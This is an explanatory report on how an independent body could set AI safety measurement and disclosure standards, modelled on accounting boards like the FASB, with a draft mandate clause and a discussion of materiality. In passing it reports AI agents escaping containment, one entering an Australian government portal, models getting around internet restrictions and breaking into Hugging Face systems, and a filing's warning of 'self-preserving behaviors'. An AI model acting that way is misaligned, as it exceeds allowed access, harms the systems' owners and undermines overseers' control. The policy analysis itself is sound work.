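# Independent standard-setting bodies for AI safety disclosures and their separation from policy

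## What a standard-setter does, and what AI developers disclose today

A standard-setter writes the rules for measuring or reporting something, but does not necessarily enforce them. The best-known examples are in accounting. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a private non-profit organisation, sets the rules that listed companies must follow to calculate their revenue, debts and profit. Many other countries follow the rules of its counterpart, the International Accounting Standards Board (IASB). Both boards leave investors, lenders and governments to decide how much debt is too much, using figures that the boards' rules make comparable. Since 2023, several writers have asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) needs a similar technical body, which would define how developers measure and disclose the safety of their most capable systems, while governments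 would still decide how much risk to accept.

### Five jobs, and who does them in finance

People loosely use "regulation" to cover at least five jobs. Policymakers decide which risks are acceptable, who bears duties, and what follows from a reported figure. Standard-setters write measurement standards and disclosure standards. A measurement standard specifies how to measure a quantity, so that two competent parties would report similar figures. A disclosure standard specifies what a company must report, in what form, when and to whom. The company then reports, and an auditor, who ought to be independent of the company, checks the report against the standard. An authority enforces the rules by punishing companies that report falsely or not at all.

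US financial reporting largely splits these jobs among different organisations. *Financial Assurance* (2024), a chapter of an AI accountability report by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a federal agency, describes the arrangement. Congress made the basic policy decisions in the 1930s, when it required companies that sell securities to the public to report on their finances. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) enforces that law. It could write the accounting rules too, but since 1973 it has recognised the FASB's. Companies prepare their accounts under those rules, and outside accounting firms audit them.

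The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors. Congress created it in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the collapse of the energy company Enron and other scandals. The PCAOB registers, inspects and disciplines audit firms, and writes the standards for how they check what companies report under the FASB's standards. The SEC approves the PCAOB's rules and budget. Because the PCAOB both writes rules and enforces them, even finance does not fully separate the five jobs.

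Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, is a current example. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 because a company must register shares with the SEC before offering them to the public. The National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) explains that SEC staff may ask a company to clarify its accounting policies or add financial information. Under an SEC rule, Anthropic's accounts to June 30 would have become too old on November 13; the company supplied third-quarter results on November 2. The SEC does not vouch for the filing, and the cover carries a notice that the Commission has neither approved the shares nor "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

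Accounting standards determine how the figures in a company's filing are calculated. Anthropic reported revenue of $16.3 billion for the first half of 2026 and a net loss of $80.7 billion. Muppidi and Hirsch, in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic’s business*, trace $72.4 billion of that loss to convertible notes, a form of debt that later turns into shares, and to other financial instruments. The notes rose in value with Anthropic's valuation, and because they are a liability, the increase counted as a loss. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, sets this loss aside as a by-product of the rising share value and calls the company profitable, citing a positive cash flow of $3.9 billion. Other readers can test that judgement against the accounts, which still show a loss of about $8.3 billion without the $72.4 billion, and can ask why profit and cash flow differ. Investors must still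 decide for themselves whether to buy the shares, but the standard lets those who disagree argue from the same figures.

### What frontier developers publish about safety

The same filing also covers safety, but in a different form. Muppidi and Hirsch report that 94 of its 335 pages deal with risk factors, including the risk that AI models could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Anthropic also warns of "self-preserving behaviors" in its models, according to *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026). The company chose these words itself, and Mowshowitz thinks they play the danger down a good deal. He may be right, but nobody can settle the question the way they would a dispute over revenue, because no generally accepted standard specifies how a company must measure the danger.

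Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, give fuller accounts in system cards, safety frameworks and incident reports. A system card, usually published when a model is released, describes the tests the developer ran on that model, the results and the safeguards it added. It grew out of the shorter "model card" that researchers proposed in 2019. A safety framework covers models that do not yet exist. It names the capabilities the developer would regard as dangerous, sets thresholds for them (levels at which a restriction or some other consequence begins) and states what the developer will do when a model reaches one. OpenAI's is called the Preparedness Framework, and Anthropic's is called the Responsible Scaling Policy. An incident report describes what a system did when something went wrong in testing or in use.

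The developer decides most of what goes into all of these documents. Recent laws, including California's, require large developers to publish some of them but leave the methods of measurement largely to the companies. A safety framework goes well beyond a company's accounts, because the developer uses it to decide how much risk is acceptable as well as how to measure the risk. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, object to this in the 2023 version of OpenAI's framework. They argue that when a system tests as high-risk, the company does not stop, but adds safeguards until it can make the case that the system falls below a threshold the company set itself. They also complain that companies have deployed reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, well before publishing full model cards for them.

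Developers' safety test results are difficult to compare. Suppose that two developers test whether a model could help a novice make a biological weapon. One gives multiple-choice questions to the model as customers will receive it, refusals included, and reports a score of 20 per cent. The other removes the refusals, asks for long written plans, has experts grade them and reports 60 per cent. The gap could come from the models, the questions, the refusals or the graders, and the scores alone do not show which. The developers' safety frameworks do not help much either, because they have no common scale. OpenAI uses "High" and "Critical" capability levels, while Anthropic has used numbered AI Safety Levels.

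With incident reports, the first problem is whether and when a report appears at all. Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), a law firm's summary of events in September, lists Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as having confirmed containment failures by AI agents, systems that carry out tasks over many steps with little supervision. In one case, an OpenAI agent got into an Australian government portal for health statistics in June, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese disclosed it on September 23. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the Australian government has since called the disclosure inadequate and plans to make rapid notification compulsory.

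Counting incidents would not make the companies comparable either. Fladgate cites a report by the news site Axios that OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents involving agents. A developer that logs every attempt to get around a restriction will have a higher count than one that logs only successful break-ins, even though it may well be the more careful of the two.

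### Proposals to borrow from accounting

In *You Can't Regulate What You Don't Understand*, the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly (2023) made an early case for treating AI disclosure as an accounting problem. He asked readers to imagine accounting rules that told companies to reflect their true financial condition but never defined the phrase. He thought the AI principles of the day, such as "Avoid unfair bias", were about as useful as such rules would be. He also complained that information from developers came out haphazardly, through research papers, earnings calls or whistleblowers, and that comparison was almost impossible. Disclosure is less haphazard now that system cards are routine, but his point about comparison still largely holds.

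O'Reilly wanted AI disclosure to work like financial reporting. An independent standards body would maintain "Generally Accepted AI Principles", modelled on the generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP) that the FASB maintains. Agencies like the SEC would enforce them, and auditors would check the disclosures. He also wanted AI rules to develop as accounting rules did. Medieval merchants developed bookkeeping for their own use, and much later lawmakers required what businesses already did. Regulators would likewise start by requiring developers to disclose the measures they use internally to manage their systems. Developers would work together on common metrics, which regulators would formalise as good practice emerged.

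This has a practical advantage, since companies already collect much of the data. But while a merchant keeps honest books for his own use, because he needs to know what his customers owe him, a developer has less reason to keep careful count of harm to strangers. O'Reilly partly concedes this. He cites the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, who noted that harms to society need broader measurement than companies usually do, and he accepts that some risks, such as those to national security, may need rules that are ahead of industry practice.

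O'Reilly (2025) returned to the comparison in *One Year Later*, a later essay that his AI Disclosures Project reposted with a new foreword. He drew on the history of securities law. The statutes of 1933 and 1934 required truthful and regular reports in a standard format, but Congress did not specify the details and "left that to the accountants". The profession then refined its practices for decades before the FASB took over standard-setting in 1973. For AI, he would begin with a register of systems, so that governments know what exists before they decide what to regulate. He thought it too early to write the standards themselves, and he left open which disclosures should be public and which should go only to auditors.

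In the foreword, written after a year, the project's members said they "didn't get very far initially" because so new a technology had no standard language. They had turned instead to telemetry, the logs and monitoring data that companies already keep, and to technical protocols with disclosure built into them. This was a small research project that could not compel disclosure, so its experience does not show that a funded body with legal backing would fail, but it suggests that agreeing on what to measure is harder than designing the institutions around the measurement. *AI Regulation*, an essay for a George Washington Law Review symposium, raises the related doubt that disclosure rules may require information that cannot be collected.

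NTIA came to accounting through the public comments on its report. PwC, one of the largest audit firms and hardly a disinterested party, told the agency that financial reporting offered AI accountability "a valuable skeleton". From the comments NTIA drew a list of features to copy:

- oversight boards like the PCAOB, to train auditors, assess their qualifications and rule on conflicts of interest;
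- yearly assessments by public companies of their internal controls over AI risk, with an auditor to attest to each assessment;
- disclosure of the terms and methods of every audit;
- collaboration between companies and regulators on managing risk;
- a federal regulator with authority across sectors, to oversee the use of AI standards.

The list has no counterpart to the FASB, although the agency describes the FASB's role at some length. The commenters' ideas would provide auditors and a regulator for AI, but leave open who would write the measures the auditors apply.

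*The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024), a preprint revised for journal publication the next year, proposes an AI Audit Standards Board to do part of that work. Manheim and his colleagues most want the board to be permanent, so that it could revise its guidance as the FASB does when new accounting questions arise. ChatGPT's underlying model and modes of interaction changed in less than a year, so they argue that an audit standard fit for the original product would have been quite insufficient by the end of 2023. The board would have auditors examine the finished product, how the company develops its models and how seriously its staff take safety. Auditors could work inside the company under confidentiality agreements, provided the agreements themselves were public. The journal version leaves the board's funding and governance to a coalition of companies,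 auditors and governments.

Manheim and colleagues draw their models from finance, aviation, nuclear power and medicine, where oversight bodies have different powers, and this difference matters for the proposal. The US Food and Drug Administration inspects manufacturers and decides whether a drug may go on sale. The FASB can only restrict how a company reports its figures. In the journal version of their paper, Manheim and colleagues also credit the FASB and the IASB with requiring auditors to report misrepresentations, but according to NTIA, the PCAOB is responsible for US auditing standards for public companies.

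The same blurring affects the board's own task. In one passage, Manheim and colleagues limit audits to establishing facts. A firm does not fail a financial audit because the auditor finds that its debts exceed its assets. Similarly, an auditor can establish whether a developer trained a model on copyrighted material, but regulators and lawmakers decide whether to permit it. But they later want standard-setters to define tests that models must pass, and to halt development or release when models fail. Anyone who writes such a test has to choose a pass mark, which is a decision about acceptable risk.

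The idea has moved closer to practice since then. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) argues for independent standard-setting and auditing rather than a regulator under White House control. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working on an industry body of their own (*OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*). Any such body will have to settle whether it can set standards without also making policy. That separation would hold if two governments that disagree about acceptable risk could both use its figures unchanged, and if either could move a threshold without asking the body to change a measure. Can anyone write AI safety standards that meet both conditions?

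## Writing the mandate: where measurement ends and policy begins

Whether anyone can meet those conditions depends first on the body's mandate, the written statement of what it may decide and what it must leave to others. The accounting boards' mandates open with short, rather vague statements of purpose. The FASB shares its mission with the Governmental Accounting Standards Board (GASB), which writes accounting rules for US state and local governments, and with the private foundation that oversees and finances both. According to a University of Michigan-Flint library guide, all three aim to improve standards "to provide useful information to investors and other users of financial reports". IAS Plus' *Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB)* gives an older wording, in which the board set out to guide and educate the public, including companies, auditors and users of accounts. The IFRS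 Foundation, the non-profit that runs the IASB, aims more broadly for transparency and efficiency in capital markets, and through them for trust, growth and long-term financial stability.

Finance ministries also pursue growth and stability. A mission statement like this would not stop a board from choosing whichever accounting method helped the banks through a bad year. The practical limits are in each board's conceptual framework, a longer document on the purpose of financial reports and the qualities of good information. IASB's *Objectives of financial reporting*, a draft that the two boards wrote together, explains that a framework is not itself a standard. It helps outsiders understand why standard-setters reached their conclusions, and it can guide companies and auditors on new problems that no standard covers yet. Critics can also hold a board to its framework, because a reason that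 appears nowhere in it is hard to defend.

### What the accounting frameworks exclude

The boards jointly drafted the chapter on useful information, and the American version is part of FASB's *Conceptual Framework for Financial Reporting* (2018). Its intended users are existing and potential investors, lenders and other creditors who are deciding whether to provide a company with resources. Employees, tax collectors and a factory's neighbours can read the accounts, but the board does not choose its methods to suit them. This narrow audience gives the board a test for comparing methods. Most of the intended users want to predict how much money they will get back and when, so the board can ask which of two methods would help them more.

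The board must also be neutral. FASB defines a neutral depiction as one "without bias in the selection or presentation of financial information", meaning that it isn't slanted to make its reception more or less favourable. In *Qualitative Characteristics of Accounting Information* (1980), which the 2018 text has replaced, FASB argued that neutrality matters more for those who set standards than for those who apply them. It said a board's main concern when writing a rule should be the relevance and reliability of the resulting information, not the rule's effect on a particular interest.

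Leasing companies opposed a rule that would make their customers record certain leases as assets and liabilities, because customers leased partly to keep debt off their balance sheets. The FASB considered the harm the companies feared and decided that it could not justify giving up better information.

The board took the same position towards governments. Some critics wanted accounting standards to serve national goals, and the FASB asked which goals they meant, such as whether the United States should make energy cheap and plentiful or conserve it for later generations. Accountants cannot change their methods every time an administration changes its policies. The board added that only neutral information is safe to use for guiding a policy and then measuring its results. This seems to me the best argument in the document. It holds even if perfect objectivity is impossible, because a government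 that distorts the figures to help its energy policy can no longer find out whether the policy worked.

Neutrality rules out even a bias towards caution. Accountants long favoured "prudence", or conservatism, which in its older form meant choosing low estimates of assets and profits. When the boards consulted on the new framework, some respondents wanted to keep prudence to counter managers' optimism. The FASB refused because prudence would be inconsistent with neutrality. It added that understating assets this year often leads a company to overstate its performance later. The IASB has since restored the word to its own framework, but uses it to mean care under uncertainty and does not permit deliberate understatement.

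The boards can be neutral and still consider the effects of their standards. They expect information to change behaviour, since information that could not affect any decision would be useless. They may require less of small companies if a requirement would cost those companies more than it is worth. The FASB also tries to predict a standard's economic effects and watches for them afterwards, because a surprising effect may be a sign that the standard misdescribes something.

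Weighing costs against benefits is harder to treat as a purely technical question. The FASB requires a standard's benefits to justify its costs, but concedes that people will assess both differently because the judgement is subjective. In 1980 the FASB wrote that a board trading one quality of information for another must try to meet the needs of society as a whole. Making that trade-off involves a modest value judgement, which the board makes without asking Congress.

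### Can a measure be neutral?

The best-known defence of neutrality comes from David Solomons, an accounting professor who in 1978 compared accounting to map-making. People judge a map by how well it represents the ground, not by where it leads them to travel. Solomons also warned that accounting would lose its credibility just as speedometers would if drivers learned that someone could falsify them to influence "driving habits". The FASB's chair Robert Herz repeated the speedometer passage in 2003, and *The politicization of accounting standard setting* (Truth in Accounting, 2020) reprints it.

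Others thought that this no longer described how boards worked. Also in 1978, the accounting historian Stephen Zeff documented the rise of what he called "economic consequences". Companies and government agencies now argued openly about how a proposed standard would affect investment, lending or a particular industry, and the boards had to take these arguments into account. In *The Politics of Accounting Standards*, a study of the British committee that the profession had set up after critics complained about how much accounting practice varied, Clarke (1981) noticed that people increasingly described standard-setting as "policy making". In *Political Aspects of Financial Accounting Standard Setting in the USA*, Fogarty, Hussein and Ketz (1994) found wide agreement that standard-setting was political but little discussion of what the politics consisted of.

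The board's decisions need not be political, even though interested parties treat standard-setting as politics. Leasing companies had commercial reasons to keep leases off their customers' balance sheets, but the customers still owed the payments.

Ruth Hines raised a deeper objection in 1988, arguing that accounts help to make the reality they report. A river exists before anyone maps it, but a company's profit depends on rules about what counts as income and when. People then act on the reported figure. A bank that reads about a loss may withdraw its credit, and the company may fail partly because the loss was reported.

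The FASB answered part of this in 1980, when it pointed out that bathroom scales and speedometers also change people's behaviour, yet nobody wants a government to tamper with them so that people lose weight or slow down. The comparison answers the complaint about feedback but not the one about definition, because a person has a weight before stepping on the scale.

Elsewhere in the same document, the board came close to conceding this when it observed that nobody can say whether a test of verbal aptitude is valid without first defining verbal aptitude. Measures of AI safety are more like aptitude tests than weighing scales. "Ability to assist a cyberattack" cannot be measured until somebody specifies the attack, the attacker and the amount of assistance.

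What a board leaves out also matters. Tinker and Sy (2017) conclude from the case studies in *Politicisation of the professions* that accounting can never be neutral in major social conflicts. In their view, a profession that stands by and allows an injustice has taken a side. Solomons had answered Tinker's earlier work by comparing accountants to journalists, who should report the news and not make it. He accepted that accountants sometimes fail at this but thought it should remain their goal. However, journalists also leave things out when they decide which events are news.

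The FASB partly addresses omissions. It noted that a map can be 99 per cent reliable and still do much harm by failing to show a bridge. In its view, an omission can destroy neutrality if it is material (large enough to change a user's decision) and somebody intends it to encourage or discourage some behaviour. This test covers a board that hides a harm to protect an industry, but not a harm that nobody thought to count.

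Defenders of neutrality can still argue that a standard may be neutral in purpose even if it is not neutral in effect. An honest exam helps the students who do well, and nobody calls it biased for that. The distinction also suggests a practical check, which is to ask whether the board would have chosen the same method if the figures had come out the other way. Outsiders cannot know the board members' motives, but they can compare the reasons a board gives in one case with those it gives in the next.

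The distinction cannot make the purpose itself neutral. Somebody decided that company accounts should serve investors and creditors before employees. When critics say that reliable information can have bad consequences, the FASB asks "consequences for whom?" and leaves other agencies to protect any interest that a standard may harm. I find this persuasive only because lawmakers had already settled much of the purpose by requiring companies to inform the people who buy their securities. A board can be neutral among possible results once someone else has decided whose decisions the figures should serve. That decision is harder for AI, because investors broadly agree that they want their money back with a return, whereas the people whom AI affects disagree about which harms matter.

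### The dispute over public services

Accounting standard-setters once faced a similar problem, when the GASB took up "service efforts and accomplishments". These are measures of what a public service costs, how much it does and what it achieves. For a fire service, they might include spending, number of calls, response time and the value of property lost. A government does not exist to make a profit, so its finances alone give citizens little idea of whether it is doing well.

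Associations of public officials, notably the Government Finance Officers Association (GFOA), opposed the project. The GFOA had helped create the GASB in 1984 and accepted its role in writing accounting rules, but held that elected officials and the managers who answer to them should choose performance measures. If a board requires every fire service to report how quickly its engines arrive, a town that moves money from engines to fire prevention will look worse on that measure, even if it has fewer fires. By choosing the measure, the board would have favoured one view of what a fire service is for.

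The GASB did not make performance reporting compulsory. It published suggested guidelines for governments that chose to report, and let them select their own measures. This kept the board out of policy, but it meant that readers cannot compare the performance of two towns that use different measures.

Officials have their own reasons to dislike league tables, but their argument holds regardless. It concerns who chooses the aims, so a legislature could have answered it by naming the services and outcomes that citizens should be able to compare. The GASB could then have worked out how to measure them. An AI standards body will need governments to make the same kind of choice if its standards are to be more than guidelines.

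### Sorting the decisions about AI

*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) contrasts a broad principle, that frontier AI systems should be safe and secure, with a specific rule, that developers must evaluate these systems for dangerous capabilities by following a set protocol. The rule can be divided into policy decisions and technical work. Requiring evaluation is a policy decision, and so, largely, is calling a capability dangerous, but writing the protocol is technical work.

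The principle only postpones the policy decision, because somebody still has to define "safe", and in the meantime the developer does. Schuett and colleagues accept this at first, under close supervision, because they think regulators know too little to write good detailed rules. They expect the rules to become more specific over time, and want policymakers to decide how specific each requirement should be and who should specify it.

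The two-governments test helps with that second choice. A decision is technical if a strict government and a lenient one would want the same answer, and policy if they would want different answers because they tolerate different amounts of risk. Some decisions have both technical and policy parts, which need to be separated.

| Decision | Kind | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| How often to repeat a test | Technical | The standard-setter |
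| How to calculate error bars, the range that probably contains the true value | Technical | The standard-setter |
| How to check that expert graders agree | Technical | The standard-setter |
| How much risk is acceptable | Policy | The government |
| What a developer must do before release | Policy | The government |
| Which hazards to measure | Mixed | The government names the hazard; the standard-setter advises whether a sound measure exists |
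| Who must report | Mixed | The government imposes the duty; the standard-setter estimates what compliance would cost developers of different sizes |
| Which attacker a test should imitate | Mixed | The government describes the attacker; the standard-setter translates this into skills, tools, time and money |

The last row is easy to mistake for a technical detail. A test protocol has to fix how much computing power the model may use and how many attempts it gets, and these limits determine what kind of attacker the test simulates. A test with a budget of $100 simulates a teenager with time to spare, and one with a budget of $1 million simulates a criminal gang or a state. If a standard-setter chose the budget on its own, it would be deciding whom the public should worry about.

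The choice of hazards has drawn the most argument, mainly in connection with independent verification organisations (IVOs), licensed outside bodies that check whether an AI system meets stated criteria. In *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) argue that lawmakers should set the criteria for which systems need checking, such as how severe and reversible the harm would be, how autonomously the system acts and how vulnerable the affected people are. Verifiers would apply these criteria and report their findings as "evidence, not verdicts", but should not decide for themselves which risks warrant government intervention. Regulators, courts, insurers and buyers would decide how to respond to the findings.

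Part of Kalkar and colleagues' reason is that qualified evaluators are few, and many of them share friends, former employers and ideas about AI risk with the developers' staff. They accept that evaluators will have opinions but, like the FASB, ask that nobody's opinions settle a finding in advance.

Legislators have drawn the line between measurement and policy in different places. According to Kalkar and colleagues, verifiers in Connecticut's pilot programme will assess systems against standards that the state sets, while a bill in Ohio would license verifiers to assess whichever risks they choose. The Ohio approach has some merit while verification is voluntary, since a verifier might notice a hazard that the legislature missed. It would be much harder to defend if assessment were mandatory.

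The argument applies more strongly to a standard-setter than to a verifier, because a gap in the standard affects everyone who relies on it, not just one verifier's clients. Kalkar and colleagues believe such a gap is already opening. They complain that most US laws and proposals centre on catastrophic risk at the most advanced companies, and so favour an agenda that developers defined over more common harms. This is a practical case of Tinker and Sy's point about standing by. Kalkar and colleagues may be right about the priorities. But if legislators chose to focus on catastrophic risk, objections belong in the legislature. A technical board that quietly corrected the list of risks would be doing what Kalkar and colleagues forbid verifiers to do.

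In their scheme, standard-setters define what verifiers "evaluate against", which leaves a gap because the phrase could mean a testing method or a pass mark. A mandate has to explicitly bar standard-setters from setting a pass mark.

### Developers' capability thresholds

Developers already publish labels that combine technical and policy decisions. In the 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI reserves the "Critical" level in cybersecurity for, roughly, a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack from a general goal. If a model reaches that level, OpenAI is to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Anthropic uses the label CB-1 for substantial help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons, and CB-2 for help with novel ones that could do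 greater damage.

A developer might test whether a model has reached CB-1 by giving the same planning exercise to two groups of novices, one with the model and one with ordinary internet search. If experts judged 10 per cent of the plans workable in the search group and 28 per cent in the group with the model, the difference of 18 percentage points would be a measurement, which another laboratory could check by repeating the trial. Whether 18 points amounts to substantial help is a judgement about risk. A government that set the threshold at 10 points would restrict the model, and one that set it at 25 would not. Both governments could use the trial result, but a statement that the model "has not reached CB-1" would be of little use to them because Anthropic has already chosen the threshold.

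The combined label has a reasonable defence. Staff need to know what to do when a result comes in, and they can see that from a label linked to a safeguard. The evidence also usually isn't a single percentage. A developer may have a dozen tests, some expert opinions and a small trial that point in different directions, and somebody must weigh them.

Weighing evidence about what a model can do is different from deciding how much capability to tolerate. Connecting the two requires an estimate of what would happen outside the laboratory, such as how many people would attempt an attack and whether a good plan would get them past the practical difficulties. The estimate concerns matters of fact, but it is so uncertain that an evaluator's hopes and fears can easily influence it. A disclosure standard could require developers to publish the test result, the estimate with its assumptions, and their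 own verdict as separate items. Developers could keep their labels for internal use.

Schuett and colleagues give a reason for this division. They assume that frontier developers are best placed to invent new safety practices, but that their incentives do not match the public interest. If both are true, governments should use the developers' skill at testing without accepting the limits they choose.

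### A model clause and three hard cases

A mandate that follows this sorting could be short. In the draft below, "the Authority" means whichever legislature or public agency has the power to make policy.

> 1. The Board shall issue standards for measuring and disclosing the properties of AI systems that the Authority has named.
> 2. The Board shall choose the method that represents a property most faithfully and usefully. It shall not choose a method because the result would help or harm a developer, a product or a policy.
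> 3. The Board shall not decide how much risk is acceptable, what result a system must achieve, or what follows from a result.
> 4. The Board may publish a measure of a property that the Authority has not named, but reporting it shall be voluntary.
> 5. Where a method depends on a choice about which risks matter, the Board shall either require results under each main option or publicly refer the choice to the Authority.

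**A margin for safety.** Testers know that they often underestimate what a model can do, because attackers will have longer to work out how to get the most from it. Under the second paragraph, the Board should correct for an error that it can estimate. If repeated trials show that a week of testing finds about two-thirds of what a month finds, a corrected score is more faithful. Raising scores further because underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates is a choice about risk, which the third paragraph leaves to the Authority.

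The FASB's main objection to prudence, that a deliberate bias is not neutral, also applies to AI. The FASB also argued that a bias in one year's accounts tends to cause the opposite bias in later years, but an exaggerated test score this year does not cause an understated one next year. Governments will also want different safety margins, and they cannot easily remove one that is already in the figure. However, the evidence for correcting a figure will often be thin. Despite its objection to prudence, the FASB said in 1980 that if two estimates were about equally likely, the accountant should use the less optimistic one. An AI board would do better to require both estimates and let each government choose between them.

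Suppose the Authority has listed biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control as hazards, and the Board's researchers then find one that isn't on the list: some chatbots make lonely users more isolated. The fourth paragraph lets the researchers publish a measure of this effect but not require anyone to use it, and the developers with the worst results will be the least likely to volunteer.

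This is roughly where the GASB ended up. Opponents could object even to a voluntary measure, since it directs attention to one harm over others, but I would accept that much influence. If a board could not point out gaps in its own list, governments would be left to learn about them from journalists or the companies. Forcing disclosure is different because it burdens some developers for the sake of a harm that no elected body has chosen to address.

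The clause is hardest to uphold if a legislature bans the release of models that give "significant" help with biological weapons and tells the Board to define "significant". Legislators like such wording because it lets them pass a law without agreeing on the limit. The third paragraph requires the Board to refuse, but then "significant" stays undefined and developers will define it themselves.

The Board could use the fifth paragraph to return the choice to the Authority with better information. It could show which existing models would fall under the ban at 10, 18 or 25 percentage points, how certain each result is, and how often a repeat of the trial would reverse it. The Authority would then have to adopt a figure in its own name. But an agency with few experts might ask the Board's staff which figure they preferred and adopt it, which would leave the policy decision with the Board in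 practice. No drafting can prevent that, so the Authority needs at least enough technical staff of its own to be able to disagree with the Board.

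## Deciding who the disclosures are for and what they must contain

Under the model clause, the Authority names the properties that developers must measure, but nobody names the people who will read the results. The accounting boards write for investors and lenders, but AI safety disclosures have at least five possible audiences. Suppose a model gives some help with biological weapons. An investor wants to know what a lawsuit or a sales ban would cost. A hospital that may buy the model cares more about its error rate. A regulator needs the test results and the safeguards, while a researcher needs enough detail to repeat the test. The people an attack would infect need someone to act for them, since few will ever read a system card.

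Partnership on AI is a non-profit that brings together companies, academics and civil society groups. Its draft *AI Disclosure Recommendations* (2026) sorts eight kinds of company report by how much six audiences use them. None of the eight is a primary source for all six audiences. Investors, regulators and insurers rely on securities filings, but safety researchers make only limited use of them. Incident reports are a primary source for regulators, business customers, insurers and researchers, but are of limited use to investors and to civil society and labour groups. These findings describe who uses the reports today, which may differ from who needs them, because people harmed in an incident, for example, can hardly use a report that nobody wrote for them.

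### Two meanings of "material"

Accountants decide what belongs in a report by asking whether it is material. The IFRS Foundation defines information as material if omitting, misstating or obscuring it could reasonably be expected to influence the decisions of the report's primary users. Applying this definition requires first deciding who those users are.

The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB), which the same foundation set up in 2021, designed its disclosures for the same readers as financial accounts. ISSB's *Sustainability-related risks and opportunities and the disclosure of material information* (2024) explains that a company must report the risks and opportunities that could affect its cash flows, access to finance or cost of capital, a test known as financial materiality. The European Sustainability Reporting Standards (ESRS) add impact materiality, which covers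 a company's effects on people and the environment. Under this "double materiality", a company must report a matter that meets either test. The European Commission kept double materiality when it revised the standards in July 2026, according to EY's *European Commission adopts revised ESRS for sustainability reporting*.

The two tests often give the same answer. Partnership on AI argues that a company's ability to make money over time depends on its relationships with people, society and natural resources. A company that poisons its customers, for example, will lose them. The argument gets weaker as the harm gets larger, because shareholders can lose no more than they invested. If a company worth $500 billion has a one-in-a-thousand chance of an accident that would bankrupt it, its shareholders' expected loss is $500 million, whether the accident would kill a hundred people or a million.

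A recent incident shows how the tests differ in practice. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI models got around restrictions on internet access during internal testing and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets.

The financial test starts with the developer's costs, such as repairs, compensation, legal fees and lost customers. A developer with $30 billion in annual revenue could reasonably leave out an incident that cost it $50 million, but it would probably have to disclose the incident if it delayed an important model by several months. The same break-in could be immediately material for a much smaller victim. Either company's report would concentrate on costs, liability and delays.

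Under the impact test, whether an incident is material depends on how grave the harm was, how many people it affected and whether they can be restored to their earlier position. A break-in of this kind puts at risk anyone who keeps work on the victim's systems, but the victim can usually repair those systems, so the actual harm might be moderate. However, impact materiality also covers potential harm, and agents that reach one company's systems might reach a hospital's next time. The incident would probably be material on that ground. The report would then have to cover who was affected, what the developer did for them and how it will prevent a repeat.

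If a monitor had stopped the agents one step before they reached Hugging Face, the financial cost would have been close to zero, and the impact test would have depended entirely on the developer's estimate of what might have happened. Yet a researcher or regulator could learn nearly as much from this near miss as from the real break-in. Neither form of materiality suits readers who mainly want to know how a safeguard failed.

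### Four designs

Partnership on AI wants companies to report on AI under the standards they already use. The ISSB's standards and the ESRS have no AI topic, so its draft makes ten recommendations for filling the gap, grouped under governance, strategy, risk management, and metrics and targets. A company would describe, for example, who on its board oversees AI, what share of its revenue comes from high-risk uses and which events trigger escalation to the board. In *Investors Need Better Information About How Companies are Using AI*, the organisation argues that companies need guidance rather than another standard, citing KPMG's finding that 96 per cent of the world's 250 largest companies already report on sustainability.

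This would be easy to adopt, and it covers both investors and people outside the company. But the draft deals with companies as a whole, so a report could describe a board's committees at length without giving any test results. The draft also describes AI metrics as being at an early stage and asks companies to judge which ones are useful, so two developers could follow all ten recommendations without publishing anything a reader could compare.

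When companies have this much discretion, many leave AI risks out. *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) examined 539 documents from the world's 100 largest listed companies and another 100 drawn at random from the next 900, looking for any acknowledgement of 24 AI risks. Of the 100 largest companies, 32 acknowledged none, and the paper estimates that 62 per cent of the largest 1,000 acknowledged none (95 per cent confidence interval: 54 to 70).

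Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85 per cent acknowledged discrimination but only 15 per cent acknowledged misalignment, the risk that a system pursues goals its makers did not intend. Almost no company of any kind mentioned dangerous capabilities, which a panel of 272 experts had placed among the most severe risks. The sample excludes developers that were not publicly listed, including several of the most advanced. A company may also manage a risk without writing about it, and a reader cannot tell such a company from one that has never considered the risk. Saeri and colleagues therefore want a standard list of risks for every company, with additions for its sector and its role in AI.

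*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes AI disclosures for investors, modeled on the SEC's 2023 cybersecurity rules. Those rules require a listed company to report a material incident within four business days on Form 8-K and to describe how it manages cyber risk in its annual report, Form 10-K. Both forms would have a separate section for AI, with machine-readable tags so that analysts could compare companies. Companies would have to report a model change or failure only if it meaningfully affected their operations, customers, legal compliance or financial results, as when a model misprices loans or an outage interrupts a service.

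To find out what companies already report, Strauss and colleagues collected 7,856 AI-related 8-K filings by 1,741 companies, from November 2022 to September 2025. Most concerned commercial agreements, financial results or a voluntary catch-all category, and few discussed safety. Among the filings with enough text to classify, a small language model rated 4,952 as positive in tone, 1,367 as negative and 1,121 as neutral. Amazon, Nvidia, Meta, Microsoft and Google filed only 56 between them. The figures don't measure how many incidents companies left unreported, and companies are likely to report good news on a form meant for business news. Still, the figures suggest that companies rarely volunteer AI failures when the form has no item for them.

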